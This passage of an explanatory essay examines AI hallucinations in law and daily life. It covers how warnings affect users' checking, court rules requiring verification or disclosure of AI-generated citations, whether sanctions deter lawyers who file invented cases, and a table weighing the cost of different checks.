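Chatbots often carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. Researchers at Boston University, including Chi B. Vu, tested more specific warnings. According to Scientific American, they told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then gave them related tasks to complete with it. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. Few students checked the maths problems, and the warning had no significant effect on whether they did.

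Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had included to mimic real deadlines. Vu told the magazine that the message "was overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". The magazine does not give the number of students or the size of the effects, so it is unclear how much extra checking the warning produced. The warning may also have had an effect in maths that was too small for the study to detect.

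Nobody appears to have tested whether people treat a legal deadline given by an AI more like a summary, which they will check after a warning, or more like a calculation, which they expect a computer to get right. The tenant would be under time pressure.

People may also become more suspicious of AI in general and still believe the answer in front of them. In the misinformation experiments, advance warnings lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence. Correcting the article afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it. Telling the tenant that the Housing Act ends at section 80 would therefore probably help her more than reminding her that chatbots can be wrong. But someone has to discover the error and reach her before she moves out. A charity could message everyone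 who received the false answer only if it kept their contact details, which some people asking about eviction would rather not give.

Making AI output easier to check may help more than strengthening the warnings. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) surveyed 432 students who had used AI for learning. Students who found checking burdensome were less motivated to protect themselves against errors, while those who felt able to check and thought checking worked were more motivated. That motivation predicted whether they intended to verify AI content. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, and people do not always do what they intend. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, note that little is known about how learning about hallucinations changes behaviour.

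Pay and immediate feedback made people in Shaw and Nave's experiment reject more wrong answers, but a tenant gets neither. A notice that names the act, links to its official text and gives the advice line's number would at least make checking easier.

### Verification rules and disclosure orders

Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and courts have begun to state it explicitly. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing vouches that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible sanctions.

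Connecticut's judges require lawyers and self-represented people to independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Breaking the rule can end a case. A rule that covers only AI output could be hard to apply when a lawyer denies having used AI, as in *State v. Smith*, because the court might first have to determine where the citation came from. Under Florida's wording, the source of the citation doesn't matter.

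The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted its own rule in November 2026. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented people must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can punish violations by disregarding the affected argument, striking the document, deciding the appeal against the offender or ordering payment. Because the rule covers quotations, it also addresses false quotations from real authorities, which a check that the authorities exist would miss. *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is also considering a verification requirement.

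Some commentators doubt that such rules add anything. A columnist for The Daily Record (2026) wrote that Florida's new wording "borders on absurd", since lawyers should obviously cite real law. The National Law Review describes the Alabama State Bar's formal opinion on AI (2026) as applying lawyers' existing duties rather than creating new ones. Harold Mooty, a federal judge in Alabama, argues in the bar's magazine (2026) that courts should not need a separate certificate about AI citations, because a lawyer's signature already certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry.

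Mooty is right that the duty already exists, but his cases show that a signature does not ensure anyone has fulfilled it. A certificate may not either, because someone who signs without reading can also certify without reading. It could even do harm if judges and opponents took it as a reason to check less, like the "verified" label on the study materials. Self-represented people are the most likely to benefit, because they may not know what a signature commits them to.

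Mooty also gives lawyers six questions to answer before filing. Most resemble the checks described earlier, but one is whether the lawyer took the authority from a reliable legal database or an official source. An office could turn this into a rule that staff may cite only what they have opened in such a source. The rule would stop invented cases, because there would be no decision to open, but staff could still misread a real one. They would have to open the decision itself and not an AI summary of it, since six of the filings in Pfefferkorn's sample involved Westlaw products. A firm with a subscription would need little more than time to read the decisions. Someone without one could use CourtListener for many cases, but might have no free way to check whether they are still good law.

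Disclosure orders require filers to state whether they used AI. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires this statement in every filing. Another judge's order in the same court, *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, requires filers to certify either that they used no generative AI in drafting or that a human personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy. Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted a disclosure order in October 2026 after prosecutors used AI for motions in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

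A judge may be able to use AI disclosures to decide which filings to examine first, but not to determine whether the law cited in them is real. Disclosure also draws suspicion to careful users and misses people who copied a citation from someone else's AI-assisted document, since they can honestly say they used no AI. Florida's state courts have moved away from requiring disclosure. According to an administrative order from Florida's Fifth Judicial Circuit (2026), the new statewide rule removes the need for local disclosure and certification requirements.

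### Do sanctions deter?

The penalties behind these rules vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware. The judge found that a third lawyer had also broken the rules of conduct but did not fine him. That lawyer had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports a harsher penalty, in which a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer who had misused AI and then destroyed the evidence from practising in the district.

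In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Ibach v. Stewart* because the appellants' lawyer had filed briefs with so many false or irrelevant citations. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026), he must pay $17,200 towards the other side's legal fees and twice the appeal's costs, and he can file in that court again only if another lawyer co-signs. A co-signer may check the citations because their own reputation is at risk, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Mata*, LoDuca signed the brief without looking up any of the cases.

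For a lawyer who thought only about money, even large fines might be too small. Suppose that checking a brief takes $1,000 worth of her time, that an unchecked brief has a 20 percent chance of containing a fake citation, and that somebody notices a fake one time in four. The expected cost of skipping the check is

0.20 × 0.25 × $3,000 = $150

with the Delaware fine, or $860 with a $17,200 penalty. She would save money by not checking in either case. If the court ran every filing through an automatic lookup and caught every fake, the two figures would rise to $600 and $3,440. Better detection can therefore make a moderate penalty more effective, although the risk of losing her licence might already be enough to make her check.

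Many offenders do not seem to make this calculation. Schwartz thought that ChatGPT was a search engine. When the lawyer in *Ibach* learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it would not happen again. According to Scientific American, a justice noted that the lawyer then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

Mooty's experience also shows that sanctions do not deter all misuse of AI. Another judge in his district had sanctioned lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* in 2025, in the first order of its kind from Alabama's federal courts. Mooty still issued three orders in his first seven months on the bench requiring lawyers to explain suspected misuse. The earlier sanctions may have reduced the problem, but nobody knows how many suspect filings there would have been without them.

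The fall in recorded cases during 2026 doesn't establish whether sanctions work. Henderson reports that Charlotin credits greater awareness of hallucinations and better models. That awareness could include the fear of sanctions, but lawyers also learn about hallucinations from training courses and colleagues, and better models help even lawyers who have never heard of *Mata*.

The new rules make it possible to test this. Researchers could randomly sample briefs from before and after the Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect, and do the same in comparable courts without such a rule. Suppose the share of briefs with an invented case falls from 12 to 6 per 1,000 in the Tenth Circuit and from 12 to 9 elsewhere. The rule would then account for a fall of about 3 per 1,000, not 6. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and researchers would need roughly 17,000 briefs in each of the four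 samples to rule it out at the usual 95 percent level. They would probably have to pool several courts and look up citations automatically. Counting published rulings about invented cases would be easier but misleading, because courts that check more carefully find more of these cases.

Harsh sanctions also have drawbacks. William Sellers, a justice of the Alabama Supreme Court, argues in the same magazine that courts should reserve them for material errors and deceit, partly because fear of punishment could keep lawyers from using a tool that saves their clients money. For less serious cases he suggests an admonishment and further training. As another alternative to sanctions, he says an appeals court could treat a brief that relies on hallucinated cases as deficient and not consider it. That is easier on the lawyer, but the client loses the argument. The two people suing their uncle lost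 their whole appeal because of what their lawyer had filed.

Leniency toward lawyers who promptly admit their errors is easier to defend. Mooty advises a lawyer who discovers an error to tell the other side quickly, identify the affected authorities and withdraw any argument that relies on them. Courts can reward this without excusing the original failure, and early disclosure reduces the time an opponent spends searching for cases that don't exist.

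### Which check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. If half an hour spent finding the Housing Act gives the tenant a nine in ten chance of discovering that section 903 is invented, it reduces her expected harm of £840 by about £756. Half an hour is too long to spend checking the invented £1 library charge. Asking the chatbot whether its rule is real takes only a few seconds, but it can't replace looking the rule up. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it wrongly answered that it was.

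| Who | Basic check | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Private user | Find the rule in the official text before paying, leaving home or giving up a claim | If the text is missing or unclear, ask an adviser before acting |
| Support desk | Let the bot state a policy only alongside the passage it comes from, and pass other questions to staff | Have a person review answers that refuse a refund or close an account |
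| Law office | Run an automatic lookup, then read every cited authority before signing | Have a second lawyer check the authorities on which the outcome depends |
| Public official | Open the authority and copy the exact passage, with its date, into the record | Get a legal adviser's confirmation before taking away someone's money, home or liberty |

A support desk handles too many routine questions for staff to read every answer, so it makes sense to build the basic check into the software. A law office can't leave its check to software, because looking up a citation won't show whether the AI has misdescribed a real case. Reading forty authorities at ten minutes each takes almost seven hours, which is a reason to cite fewer.

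Public officials have the best reason to accept a slow check, since the person who suffers from their mistake may never see the record. They should also send that person the passage they relied on. If a benefits clerk has to paste in the text of an invented "Circular 14" before rejecting a claim, she will discover while the claimant is still receiving the money that she can't find it.
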